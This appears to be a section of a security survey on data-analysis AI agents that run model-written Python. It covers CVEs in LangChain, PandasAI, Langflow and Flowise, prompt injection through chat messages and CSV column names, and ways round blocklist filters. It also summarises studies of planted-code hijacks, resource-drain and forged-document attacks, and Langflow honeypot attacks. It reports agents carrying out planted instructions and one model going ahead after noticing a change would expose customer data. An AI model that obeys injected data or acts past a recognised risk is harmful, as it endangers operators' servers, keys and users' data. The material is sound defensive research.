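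Other surveys have looked beyond hosting platforms to services that people run on their own servers. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) identified 320,102 such services across 15 frameworks and found that insecure default settings were common. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) checked 63,243 services that responded and matched 45.6% to at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. It compared version numbers with published vulnerability reports, without attempting an attack. Ollama (which serves models), Open WebUI (a chat interface) and Dify (a tool for building AI apps) accounted for 91.6% of the vulnerable services. Few of these are likely to be demos that analyze a stranger's CSV file, but running one on the same server as a demo gives attackers another way into that server.

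## Vulnerability reports on agents that read CSV files

The simplest way to build an agent that answers questions about a CSV file is to send the question to a model and run the Python it returns. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers reported this design as a security flaw in four popular tools: LangChain, PandasAI, Langflow and Flowise. The maintainers responded with warnings, filters and optional sandboxes. In PandasAI and Flowise, researchers got past the new filters within months.

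### LangChain's opt-in flag

Liu and colleagues traced a path from a visitor's question to Python's `exec` function through LangChain's table agents. LangChain's developers couldn't remove that path without removing the feature, so they made programmers opt in. *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl*, Yurtsev's June 2024 change to LangChain's code, made the agents for pandas and two similar libraries stop with an error unless the programmer sets `allow_dangerous_code` to true. Once the flag is on, the agent uses the same Python tool as before, with the same access to the server.

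The change also added the flag to an older component that turns word problems into Python. This component already checked the generated code against a short list of forbidden functions, including `eval` and `exec`, and limited which variables the code could use. In the new notice, LangChain's developers wrote that such guardrails "will not deter sophisticated attackers" and do not replace a sandbox. Nearly two years later, Flowise tried to fix its CSV agent with a longer list of the same kind.

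The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) treats the lack of an opt-in step as a flaw in its own right. *CVE-2024-38459 Detail* (2024), which the NVD published on 16 June, covers versions of LangChain's experimental package before 0.0.61 because they gave access to the Python tool without that step. Version 0.0.61 is fixed by that standard, but programmers must set the opt-in flag for the agent to work, and a visitor to the resulting demo can then do exactly as much as before.

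### PandasAI's filters and optional sandbox

The PandasAI library checked the model's code before running it, but the checks failed. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's red team, which attacks NVIDIA's own systems to find weaknesses, reviewed an internal data-analysis tool that used PandasAI.

The tool checked whether a question's topic was allowed, then extracted a description of the data and the type of chart for the model that wrote the code. The red team wrote one message with a part for each step. One part got past the topic check, and another made the extraction step pass on an instruction for the next model to return code that the red team had supplied. The code reached the operating system through a module that pandas had loaded. PandasAI treated pandas as safe, and its checks didn't cover everything that pandas made available.

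In another demonstration, the red team replaced the language model with a few lines of software that always returned the same harmful code, then asked an ordinary question about sales. The code added an entry to the filter's list of permitted names and used that entry to run a system command. A better-behaved model would not fix the filter, since the test involved no model. The code could change the filter's settings because they were in the same Python process as the code the filter was supposed to restrict.

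An outside researcher publicly reported an initial problem in April 2023. NVIDIA sent the maintainers its own findings on 27 June 2024, and the maintainers released their first countermeasures on 16 July. In October, NVIDIA brought in the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software makers handle vulnerability reports. The maintainers confirmed on 20 November that they had blocked the original demonstration. Five days later, NVIDIA shared an updated demonstration that showed remaining ways around the checks.

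The flaw became public as CVE-2024-12366 on 11 February 2025. CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) says the maintainers responded with three security settings (standard, advanced and none) and a sandbox. NVIDIA describes an "Advanced Security Agent", which uses a language model to check whether the code is safe, and a sandbox extension, which runs the code in a container. NVIDIA considers the model-based check open to further bypasses. The container is a more substantial improvement, but developers have to choose to use it.

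The public records disagree on which versions are vulnerable. The CERT Coordination Center lists 2.4.3 and earlier, while GitLab's *CVE-2024-12366* (2025) lists only versions up to 2.4.2, so a scanner that relies on GitLab's data could pass 2.4.3. In May 2026 GitLab still listed no fixed version. For an operator, the version number matters less than whether the sandbox is running.

### Langflow's hardcoded consent

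Langflow lets people build language-model apps by connecting boxes on a screen. One of these boxes, the CSV Agent, is a wrapper around LangChain's agent. Corgea's *Langflow has Remote Code Execution in CSV Agent* shows that Langflow's developers hardcoded `allow_dangerous_code=True` in the wrapper, and no button or server setting could turn it off. LangChain had designed the flag to make programmers think before allowing dangerous code, but Langflow's developers made that choice for everyone who used the box.

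A vulnerable app needed only a chat input, the CSV Agent and a chat output, connected in that order. The reporter typed a message in the format that the agent's model uses to request its Python tool, and the server ran the command in the message. The malicious input was the chat message, so the CSV file could be ordinary. The security company sv0 (2026) points out that the tool had all the permissions of the server process and could access any credentials that process could read.

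NVD's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026) gives 25 February as the date of the public record. OSV's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists a CVSS score of 9.8 and a fix in version 1.8.0. The reporter had recommended setting the flag to false or removing it, with a visible switch, off by default, for anyone who needed the feature.

Such a switch gives operators the warning they had missed, but it doesn't make the agent safe to run. An operator who wants a public CSV demo has to turn the switch on and isolate the agent separately.

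### Flowise's two fixes

Flowise, another drag-and-drop tool, had a blocklist before the first of these reports. The flaw that GitLab lists as CVE-2026-41264 was in its CSV agent, which used pandas to extract a file's column names and data types, then put them into a prompt with the visitor's question. The prompt included an instruction to write only table operations and a warning that the software would reject anything else. Flowise checked the model's reply against its blocklist and then ran it.

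This agent didn't put any rows in the prompt, but an attacker could still plant an instruction in a column name. OSV's *GHSA-v38x-c887-992f* describes that attack on a sister component for Airtable, an online service that stores tables.

The researchers tested Flowise version 3.0.13. Its blocklist was meant to let the model's code import only pandas and numpy, a library for numerical work. But the rule checked only the first name after the word "import", so code could import a forbidden library by listing it after a permitted one. Zero Day Initiative's *FlowiseAI Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), from Trend Micro's programme for reporting software flaws, shows that Flowise received the report on 26 February. *Flowise* (2026), a security bulletin, dates the advisory to 15 April and gives 3.1.0 as the fixed version. Zero Day Initiative published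 its own notice on 24 June.

The fix made the blocklist stricter. By version 3.1.1, Flowise loaded pandas and numpy itself and forbade the model's code from importing anything. Corgea's *Flowise* entry for CVE-2026-69256 lists 38 forbidden patterns, covering imports, functions that run text as code, and features that let a program inspect Python's internals. Code that passed the check still ran in the same place.

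On 23 April, eight days after the advisory, Flowise received another report about the same agent from Dre Cura, one of the two researchers behind the February report. Cura had found eight ways past the blocklist in version 3.1.1. Corgea's *Flowise* entry for this flaw, CVE-2026-70477, also identifies the larger problem, which is that the Python runtime was not isolated from the server's operating system.

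That runtime was Pyodide, a version of Python that can run in a web browser, where it has no more access to the visitor's computer than any other web page. Flowise ran it on the server, inside Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. By default, Pyodide lets Python code call the JavaScript around it, and on a server that JavaScript can read files and start other programs. Running code in the visitor's browser had protected two of the apps that Liu and colleagues attacked, but a browser runtime loses that protection when it runs on a server.

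A visitor could attack through the chat box, though success might take several attempts and depended on the model. Someone with permission to edit the app could attack more reliably by connecting it to a fake model server that always returned the attacker's code.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) made the flaw public on 4 August and listed a CVSS score of 9.0 and a fix in version 3.1.3. Zero Day Initiative, which had handled the report, published its notice, *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), on 9 September.

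Accounts of what 3.1.3 changed are less clear. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-70477* says the patch abandoned the blocklist and banned all imports. That can't be the main difference, because the April report already lists a general ban on imports among the rules that Cura bypassed. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-69264* is more convincing about another part of the patch. Earlier versions pasted the encoded contents of the CSV file into the text of a Python program, while the new version passes them as a separate value, much as parameterised database queries pass their inputs.

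That stops a forged upload from breaking out of the quotation marks and becoming code. It does not restrict what the model's own code can do. Corgea's *Flowise* entry for CVE-2026-69264 had also recommended cutting Pyodide's link to the server's JavaScript, but none of these accounts describes 3.1.3 as doing so. Operators who have upgraded should still sandbox the whole Flowise server before letting strangers use its CSV agent.

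### Why a blocklist fails against Python

A blocklist searches a program's text before the program runs, but Python determines what many names refer to only while the program is running. A program can assemble a forbidden name from fragments, so the full name never appears in the text. It can also give a forbidden function a new name and call it by that name. Or it can start with an ordinary value, such as a number, and follow Python's internal links from that value to its type, then to other types, and then to the code that loads modules. Cura's eight bypasses used variations on these methods. Each new rule blocks one way of writing an attack but leaves the dangerous function available to anyone who finds another.

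The filter and Python may also interpret the same text differently. Flowise's JavaScript filter compared letters exactly as they appeared, while Python converts certain unusual Unicode letters in names into ordinary ones. Corgea's *Flowise* entry for CVE-2026-70470 shows that this difference alone was enough to bypass the list in version 3.1.2.

Some attacks need no forbidden name because they use pandas' own functions. Pandas can load a pickle file, which may run code, and no pattern on Flowise's list covered the loading function. OSV's *CVE-2026-73487* (2026) describes how a function that reads data could send a visitor's table elsewhere or contact services on the operator's internal network. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73484* mentions ordinary methods for saving a table, which could write files anywhere the server process had permission.

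Flowise could add all these functions to its blocklist, but honest visitors use some of them. Someone who uploads a CSV may well want a cleaned copy back, and a filter based only on function names can't distinguish saving that copy to the visitor's folder from overwriting the app's own program file. Extending the blocklist would therefore remove useful features well before the agent was safe.

A filter also can't block code it never checks. Flowise checked the model's reply but not the short program that opened the uploaded file. GitLab lists another report of that gap, whose finder gives partial credit to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One case doesn't show how often AI finds such flaws, but attackers can now use AI to search a public filter for omissions.

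The CERT Coordination Center reports that NVIDIA also got around PandasAI's allowed lists, which permit only approved names. An approved library can give code access to many other functions, as pandas did there. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, also rules out any general method for deciding from a program's text how it will behave. A checker can still be safe if it rejects everything it cannot prove harmless, but it then permits only a small language for sums, averages and similar operations, which is close to giving the model a fixed set of tools.

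Blocklists stop crude attempts, and a rejected request can alert the operator to an attack. For this reason, NVIDIA recommends filtering as an additional layer, though not as the main protection.

### Who should make it safe?

Suppose a visitor tries to read the operator's API key from the server's environment variables. A warning flag won't stop this once the programmer has switched it on. A blocklist may stop the first few attempts, but the visitor can keep trying different code. If the code runs in a separate container that never received the key, it won't find the key even if it runs without error, so nobody has to predict how the attacker will write it.

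Isolation is more work, however. Maintainers can add a flag in a few lines or ship a blocklist inside the library, but a container needs a suitable host, memory, and a way to move files in and out. Many users of these libraries have no attacker to worry about because they analyze their own files on their own laptops, so compulsory isolation would mostly be a nuisance for them.

The maintainers' best argument for leaving safety to the operator is that only the operator knows whether strangers can reach the agent, what else is on the server and what kind of isolation the host supports. Running Python is also the feature that users came for, and LangChain warns plainly in its documentation that it requires a sandbox. The pandas maintainers took a similar position on pickle files. PandasAI also leaves the decision to whoever installs the library, offering three settings, one of which turns the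 security features off.

The argument is weaker when the person who accepts the risk is not the person who runs the demo. LangChain warned Langflow's programmers, who set the flag and gave operators the agent without the warning. sv0 criticises Langflow's unsafe default but notes that operators had no obvious sign that their CSV box could run code. Operators who chose a drag-and-drop tool to avoid programming were unlikely to search its source code for a LangChain option.

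Flowise's defaults make the problem worse. Flowise includes a template for a CSV agent, and according to Corgea's entry for CVE-2026-69264, new apps accept chat requests without an API key unless the builder adds one. A beginner who follows the template can end up with a public code-running demo without making any decision that looks dangerous.

A weak filter can also mislead operators more than a blunt warning, such as an option with "dangerous" in its name. When Flowise's blocklist rejects a program, the error message gives "security reasons" as the explanation, so an operator has some reason to think that Flowise is keeping dangerous code out.

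The CVE system treats essentially the same ability to run Python as a documented feature in LangChain, once the programmer has opted in, and as a critical flaw in Langflow, where the operator had no choice. This distinction is a sensible way to assign blame for a missing warning, but it does not settle the dispute, and an operator can learn little from it about what a visitor can do. Tools for non-programmers should have safe defaults, because their users cannot be expected to notice unsafe ones. Until these tools have safe defaults, operators have to isolate the agent themselves, since their own keys and servers are at risk.

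### What the severity scores leave out

An advisory with a working demonstration is good evidence that a flaw exists in a particular version, and it shows operators what an attacker needs. For CVE-2026-70477, the target must run an old enough version of Flowise and have an app with a CSV agent. The attacker needs access to that app's chat box, and the model must write the harmful code. The advisory does not show how many public demos meet all these conditions.

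CVSS scores measure how serious a successful attack could be and how hard it would be to carry out, and even rating the difficulty involves judgement. CVE-2026-41264 scored 9.8 and CVE-2026-70477 scored 9.0, although a visitor exploits both by getting a model to write code that the blocklist misses. The scores differ partly because the scorers rated the earlier attack's complexity as low and the later one's as high. This difference is no reason to think that version 3.1.1 was meaningfully safer than 3.0.13.

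A separate score, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting flowise package, versions &lt;3.1.3* (2026) lists 0.44% for CVE-2026-70477. For the Langflow flaw, Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026) lists 37.4%, about 85 times as high, although both flaws are rated critical. The Langflow flaw may score higher partly because attackers already target Langflow and have exploited another flaw in it, CVE-2026-33017. But EPSS is only a forecast, and the Genevois Informatique record shows that CVE-2026-27966 was not on the US government's list of flaws with known exploitation.

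There is similarly little evidence of attacks on PandasAI. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-12366* (2025) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that found no exploitation but rated the possible technical impact as total. CISA made that assessment on the day the flaw became public, so it does not cover the months that followed.

The number of advisories does not measure risk either. At least four Flowise records point to the same code change in 3.1.3, and several describe different ways to bypass one filter. Other records concern a field where app builders can enter their own code for reading a file. GCVE's *GHSA-9WC7-MJ3F-74XV* (2026) described an attack through that field on 16 April, and Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV_Agent customReadCSV Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) records another report about it six days later. Both attacks require an account, so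 an ordinary visitor to a demo could not use them directly.

Flowise has so many CVE records partly because researchers have examined it repeatedly. A little-known CSV agent with the same design may have none only because nobody has examined it.

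## Experiments with poisoned data

A vulnerability report shows that an attack can work against one version of one tool. To find out how often such attacks work and how much damage they do, researchers have to run many of them under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues did this in June 2026, with 3,075 tests on six data-analysis agents. Code planted in a data field had some unauthorised effect in 16% to 68% of tests on the four open-source agents, and in none of the tests on Databricks, one of the two commercial services.

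### How the study worked

The open-source agents were DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA, all of which run Python that a model writes. Databricks Genie Code does too, while Google's BigQuery agent writes only SQL queries. DeepAnalyze comes with its own small model, and the other three open-source agents used DeepSeek-V3.2.

The attackers are again an outside contributor of data and a malicious employee, who can type prompts over several turns. Neither can change the agent's code or the database software. They may try to hijack, mislead or drain the agent. A hijack succeeds if the agent does anything its rules forbid, even if the effect is limited to one reply. An attempt to mislead the agent succeeds if it reports a figure within 10% of one the attacker chose. An attempt to drain it succeeds if a request uses more than five times the time or tokens of an ordinary request on the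 same database.

Wang and colleagues devised 14 attack techniques. For each one, a language model produced 25 concrete attacks, or payloads, by fitting five templates to the real tables and columns of five databases. The researchers tested five of the agents with all 350 payloads and BigQuery with 275, because BigQuery lacks features that three of the techniques need. The remaining 1,050 tests repeated the full set on DB-GPT with three other models. The researchers did not change the payloads once testing began, whereas a persistent visitor to a demo would revise attacks that failed.

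Averaging the published success rates by goal gives the following picture:

| Agent | Hijack | Mislead | Drain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DataInterpreter | 24% | 4% | 5% |
| DB-GPT | 41% | 31% | 34% |
| DeepAnalyze | 23% | 71% | 41% |
| LAMBDA | 37% | 23% | 38% |
| Databricks | 1% | 57% | 55% |
| BigQuery | 14% | 60% | 9% |

Databricks stopped all but one of 150 hijacking attempts, but attacks meant to drain computing resources succeeded against it more often than against any open-source agent. The resource-drain figures for the commercial services are less certain because those services don't expose the token counts and running times that the researchers used to grade the open-source agents.

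The study models a company whose staff query shared databases, and some of its attacks make little sense on a public demo. In one, an employee asks for the total tax across all regions, then for the total without the North, where only one taxpayer lives, and subtracts to get that person's tax. A demo that contains only the visitor's own file has no such secret in it. Planted code, resource-heavy requests and misleading documents are much more relevant to public demos, since an attacker needs only a question box and a file to use them.

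### Code planted in data fields

Planting Python or shell commands for the model to copy into its own program was the most effective of the six hijack techniques. It succeeded most often against DB-GPT, at 68%, and its lowest success rate among the open-source agents was 16%.

These percentages are based on only 25 payloads per technique, so one case changes a rate by four percentage points. DB-GPT's 68% is 17 cases out of 25, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 83%. The lowest nonzero rate is four cases, with an interval of 6% to 35%. Even Databricks' zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%.

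The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the 25 payloads came from only five templates. If a template works on DB-GPT with a finance database, it will probably also work with a marketing one, so the cases are not fully independent. The payloads also don't represent what attackers will choose to send. The figures are good evidence that the attack works on ordinary agents, but they can't reliably predict how often it would work on a particular demo.

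An attack counts as successful if it has any unauthorised effect, even one short of a takeover, so the 68% includes cases where the damage may have been limited to one reply.

Databricks' result is encouraging but hard to interpret. In many of the failed hijacks, its agent cited a security or product policy, and Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should keep such rules in the model's context throughout a session. But because they tested the service from outside, they couldn't separate the effect of those rules from that of the model, hidden filters or the service's isolation. They also did not try to compromise the host or leave anything running on the commercial services. Without execution traces, they could have missed an attack that left the visible answer unchanged, such as the planted note that creates an empty file while the revenue table stays correct.

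### How far the effects spread

For the open-source agents, Wang and colleagues graded each hijack on a five-level scale they call the blast radius. It records the furthest point that any unauthorised effect reached. Converted from percentages to cases, the results for the 150 hijack payloads were:

| Furthest effect | DataInterpreter | DB-GPT | DeepAnalyze | LAMBDA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0: none, attack blocked | 114 | 89 | 115 | 95 |
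| 1: one reply | 10 | 16 | 5 | 19 |
| 2: the rest of the session | 12 | 28 | 26 | 29 |
| 3: the agent's container or sandbox | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 4: the host, the network or files outside the workspace | 14 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

DB-GPT had the most successful hijacks, 61, but none got out of its Docker container. Seventeen reached the container. On the other three agents, attacks either stayed within the conversation or reached something outside the agent's authorised workspace. DeepAnalyze, for example, runs the model's code inside its own process, without a sandbox.

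This matters more to an operator than the success rates. The agent that was easiest to hijack did the least damage to its surroundings, because its protection did not depend on the model detecting the attack. The top level covers everything from reading a file in the wrong folder to controlling the machine, so its 25 cases are not equally serious. In the worst of them, the attacker could set up scheduled jobs that kept running malicious commands.

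DataInterpreter had the lowest attack success rate, with 45 successes in 350 attempts (13%) against 33% to 42% for the other three agents, partly because it often failed to connect to the database and so never read the planted attack. When the researchers tried to mislead it, it frequently answered zero, which was wrong but not the attacker's figure, so the attack counted as a failure. It was dangerous when it did connect, as 14 of the 36 successful hijacks reached the top level, a far larger share than on any other agent.

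A good experiment has to separate agents that avoid harm from agents that can't do the job. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents, which edit and run software projects. It pairs each of its 212 attack tasks with a harmless task that needs much the same steps. An agent's safety score includes only the attack tasks whose harmless pair it completed in all four attempts.

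The difference is large for weak models. In the coding tool Claude Code, the small model Qwen3.5-4B passed 52% of the twins and caused harm on 95% of the attack tasks whose twins it passed. If every task with a failed twin had counted as safe, its harm rate would have been about 50%. An operator who tests a demo with a poisoned CSV should also check that the agent can answer the same question about a clean copy.

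### Changing the model

DB-GPT used the same container and the same 350 payloads with each of four models, which makes it the cleanest comparison of models in the study by Wang and colleagues:

| Model in DB-GPT | Planted code | 95% interval | Planted SQL | All 14 techniques |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 48–83% | 24% | 36% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 30–67% | 44% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 27–63% | 24% | 17% |
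| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 6–35% | 48% | 17% |

The gap between DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 on planted code is too large to be due to chance. The middle of the ranking is much less certain, because Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash differ by a single case, and Sonnet 4.6's interval overlaps widely with DeepSeek-V3.2's.

GPT-5.2's advantage also disappears when the attacker plants SQL instead of Python, as it then had the highest rate of the four models, 48%. Across all 14 techniques, the three alternatives to DeepSeek-V3.2 had almost identical rates, about half of DeepSeek-V3.2's. An operator using DB-GPT would have gained a good deal by switching from DeepSeek-V3.2 to any of the other three, but which one they chose would have made very little difference.

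### Planted code in software projects

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, tested a similar attack on agents that work with software. In each of 20 real projects, they altered a file so that running it would send a secret to an outside server. They then asked OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.4, to carry out an ordinary task in the project, and set up a fake server to see whether the secret arrived. They did 1,920 runs, about 480 for each of four tasks.

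The secret arrived in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests (95% interval: 41% to 50%). The rate was 24.9% for installing the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. The installation figure is not strictly comparable because the researchers put the code for that task in a different file, while the other three tasks all used a poisoned test file. An innocent request to run the tests was therefore about five times as likely to let the attack succeed as a request to fix a bug.

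Agents seem to inspect setup files more than test files, which they treat as something to run. Among runs in which the agent had read the poisoned file, the theft succeeded 51% of the time during testing, and the agent raised a warning 11% of the time. During installation, those rates were 26% and 36%. The published rates also imply that about one in six successful thefts during testing happened without the agent reading the file, since running the tests could run the planted code anyway, so more careful reading would not have stopped them.

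The 45.5% figure is within the range that Wang and colleagues found for planted code, although it measures a more demanding outcome, actual theft over the network. It applies most directly to demos that accept scripts, notebooks or whole project folders, not just CSV files.

Zhu and colleagues also gave some of the agents explicit security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. These agents raised more warnings, but thefts did not clearly fall, often because the warning came after the code had run. This result seems to conflict with the suggestion that persistent policy instructions protected Databricks. One possible explanation is that a service can refuse an action before it happens, while the agents in this experiment had permission to do everything without asking.

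The two studies' results conflict more directly on models. In DB-GPT, attacks with planted code succeeded three times as often against Sonnet 4.6 as against GPT-5.2. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code was the most resistant combination, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 running in Codex were the least resistant. The studies differ in both the GPT versions and the harness, the program that gives the model tools and standing instructions.

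Feng and colleagues found that the same model can cause harm much more often in one harness than in another. They tested 11 models in up to five harnesses and counted a task as harmful if any of four runs caused harm. GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of eligible tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, and on 77.0% in Codex. It passed 96.2% of the harmless versions of the tasks in both harnesses, so a difference in ability can't explain the gap.

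Part of the reason may be that Codex instructs the model to keep going until it has resolved the request. In one Codex run, Kimi-K3 recognised that a change would expose customer data and considered pausing, but went ahead because of the harness's instruction to work autonomously. In another run, the same model interpreted that instruction differently and stopped. Not every model does so much worse in Codex, though. Qwen3.8-Max caused harm on 24.3% of tasks there, against 33.3% in Claude Code. A ranking of models inside DB-GPT is therefore weak evidence about the same models inside LangChain or a home-made demo, and operators need to test the combination of model and framework they plan to publish.

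Ten of the 11 models caused harm more often when the attack came from files, command output or other surrounding content than when the user's own request was dangerous. The two groups contained different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Its harm rate for attacks in surrounding content was 40 percentage points lower than that of Opus 4.6 on tasks that both versions could do. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code still caused harm on 20.9% of tasks overall.

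The four repeated runs also show roughly how much a visitor gains by retrying the same attack. Across all models and harnesses, a single run caused harm 46% of the time, and at least one of four runs did so 55% of the time. If the runs had been independent, each with a 46% chance of causing harm, the second figure would have been 91%. On most tasks, the attack worked either nearly every time or hardly ever, so an attacker gains more by changing the attack than by repeating it.

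### Exhausting the server

A drain attack doesn't require any forbidden action. The visitor asks for a legitimate but enormous analysis, and the model writes valid code without information about how long it will take to run. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the visitor asks to compare every customer with every similar customer in a table of 30 million rows.

The most striking results came from LAMBDA, where successful attacks using computationally heavy queries took on average 46.2 times as long as ordinary requests. That average covers only the nine of 25 payloads that met the test for success. Eight of those nine ran past the researchers' 30-minute limit, so the full slowdown could have been greater. In one case, the query paired every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another the same size, about 190 trillion pairs in all. LAMBDA had no way to cancel a running query,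 and the agent stopped responding until the limit ended the test.

Even a small file can use up a demo's memory. Joining a 50,000-row CSV to itself on a column where every row has the same value produces 2.5 billion rows, and a single column of 64-bit numbers at that length takes up 20 gigabytes. An outsider could plant these repeated values in a dataset, and an honest visitor could then trigger the problem by asking for the join.

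Other drain attacks keep the agent busy with many small steps. A visitor might ask it to find every transaction that may need review and to keep refining until it has missed none. Another visitor might ask for a defect rate in both SQL and Python and insist that the answers match. Some SQL systems round 37 divided by 1,000 down to zero, while Python gives 0.037, and the agent may keep rerunning the analysis to reconcile them. This mismatch attack worked only 12% to 20% of the time on the open-source agents, because many of them skipped the second check or settled on one answer. Requests with many low-value branches succeeded more often, reaching 68% on DeepAnalyze and 76% on Databricks.

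Not all of these successes would trouble an operator. A request that uses five times the resources of a light one may still use little, and raising the threshold from five times to ten lowers DB-GPT's average drain rate from 34% to 13%. LAMBDA's heavy queries are more worrying because almost every one that passed the fivefold threshold also passed the twentyfold one. A spending cap on model calls would not have helped with those, since the database query took up the time.

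The model is unlikely to refuse such requests. *Running in CIRCLE* tested seven OpenAI and Google models from 2025, connected to their providers' code interpreters, with 1,260 prompts designed to use up processor time, memory or disk space. The prompts were typed requests, with no planted files. Sixty asked for the heavy work outright, and 1,200 gave an innocent reason for it, such as tuning a server. Refusal rates ranged from 0.5% for GPT-4.1 to 7.1% for o4-mini, which also completed 70.2% of the tasks.

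Those low refusal rates are not necessarily a fault. One task is to create a million small pandas tables and report the memory used, which a programmer might reasonably want to know, and a model that refused all heavy computation would be poor at data analysis. A fixed time limit works better than refusal. Google's interpreter stopped code after 30 seconds, and 65.1% of the tasks given to Gemini 2.5 Pro ended in a timeout.

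### Wrong answers from planted documents

The most successful way to mislead an agent was to plant a document that contradicted the data. Wang and colleagues found that agents tend to rely on a written document over a table or its column descriptions. The planted document determined the answer in all 25 cases on DeepAnalyze, 52% of cases on DB-GPT and 16% on LAMBDA. On the commercial services, the rate was 80% for Databricks and 84% for BigQuery. The BigQuery figure applies only when the agent has already received the document as plain text, because the researchers bypassed its normal step for extracting text from files.

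A forged policy document that looked newer or more detailed than the real one worked almost as well, succeeding 80% of the time on Databricks and 88% on BigQuery. False facts in column comments and description fields succeeded at most 40% of the time on any agent, mainly because agents often didn't read those fields.

If a demo accepts only one CSV file per session, an attacker cannot plant a separate document. But public datasets often come with a readme or a data dictionary, and visitors may upload these too if the demo accepts several files. Someone who republishes a popular dataset with an altered data dictionary could change the results of everyone who uses the two files together.

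Changing the model helped with some of these attacks. In DB-GPT, documents that contradicted the data succeeded 52% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 8% to 12% of the time with the other three models. Forged policies, however, succeeded more often with Sonnet 4.6 (44%) than with DeepSeek-V3.2 (36%). Some attacks that presented a distortion as a reasonable statistical choice, such as capping large values at a threshold, worked on all four models.

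The earlier five-row sales file shows why capping is hard to catch. If the agent follows a note to treat any sale above 1,000 as an outlier and count it as 1,000, total revenue drops from 5,100 to 4,470, about 12% too low. Analysts do cap outliers, so neither the instruction nor the code looks suspicious. A sandbox doesn't help, because the code only does arithmetic on the visitor's own data. Wang and colleagues recommend that agents keep track of where each rule came from and follow a stated order of trust when sources disagree.

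Office documents can also hide misleading content from a visitor who checks the file first. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) tested such documents on four chat assistants and four coding agents, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and Codex, using everyday requests such as summarising a report or looking up a value. Hidden content misled five of the eight systems in all ten trials.

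## Attacks recorded on exposed services

In March 2026, attackers began exploiting CVE-2026-33017, a flaw in Langflow, within a day of its disclosure. The flaw was in a feature for sharing apps with the public and was unrelated to Langflow's CSV agent. The attackers ran Python on other people's servers without prompting a language model.

### A flaw in public sharing

Apps built in Langflow are called flows, and a builder can make one public so that visitors can use it without an account. The server must then accept some requests from visitors who have not logged in, including one to load the public flow and prepare it to run. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), a copy of the security advisory, shows that a caller could attach their own flow to this request, and the server would load it instead of the builder's. Flows can contain Python code, and Langflow passed the caller's code to `exec`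 without a sandbox. Some of that code ran while the server was still assembling the flow.

The attacker needed the ID of a public flow, which anyone could find in a shared link. The advisory describes public flows as common for demos. A server without one was little safer, because by default Langflow let any caller obtain an administrator's login token and create a public flow.

A year earlier, Langflow's developers had fixed a similar flaw, CVE-2025-3248, by requiring a login. They couldn't do that here because the feature was meant for people without a login. The advisory recommended that the server ignore any flow the caller sent and load only the saved one. This change would not affect honest visitors, but the CSV agent has no similarly easy fix.

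### The first two days

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes attacks that the security company recorded on its own decoy servers. Within hours of the advisory, Sysdig set up vulnerable copies of Langflow with several cloud providers as honeypots, servers that researchers leave open to attack and monitor. The advisory came out at 20:05 UTC on 17 March, and the first attack reached a honeypot at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours later.

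Identical code arrived from four internet addresses within 35 minutes, apparently sent by an automated vulnerability scanner. The code only checked which account the server was running under and sent the answer to an outside address, so the sender would know the attack had worked. Sysdig thinks one person was probably behind all four addresses.

Attackers at two other addresses went further, using custom scripts. One listed the server's folders, read its file of user accounts and tried to download another program from a machine prepared in advance. The other copied the server's environment variables, searched for databases and settings files, and read the files that held the app's secrets. The theft of environment variables began less than 25 hours after the advisory. Langflow servers often hold keys for model providers, databases and cloud accounts, and an intruder could take much the same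 things from a demo that runs code.

Both addresses sent data to the same control server, which suggests that they also belonged to one operator. The attacks from the six addresses that Sysdig recorded in 48 hours may therefore have come from only two attackers.

OSV's copy of the advisory, last modified 11 minutes after publication, includes a complete working attack, which the first attackers may have copied. Sysdig says that no public demonstration code existed when the attacks began, and concludes that attackers built their exploits from the advisory's description. If they copied the attack instead, the 20-hour delay shows that somebody was watching for new advisories, but is little evidence of that person's skill. Attacks may also have started sooner on servers that Sysdig wasn't monitoring.

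On 25 March, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited and gave federal agencies until 8 April to deal with it (NVD, 2026). This supports Sysdig's account that attackers were using the flaw, but the NVD entry doesn't identify any victims.

Operators could not yet solve the problem by updating. *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* (Engelberg and Ouzan, 2026) reported on 26 March that version 1.8.2 was still open to attack, although public sources described it as patched. The fix, version 1.9.0, had not come out. Anyone who had installed version 1.8.0 to fix the CSV agent was also exposed. Until 1.9.0 came out, the safe choices were to block the vulnerable address, restrict access to the server or take it offline.

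### What attackers did with more time

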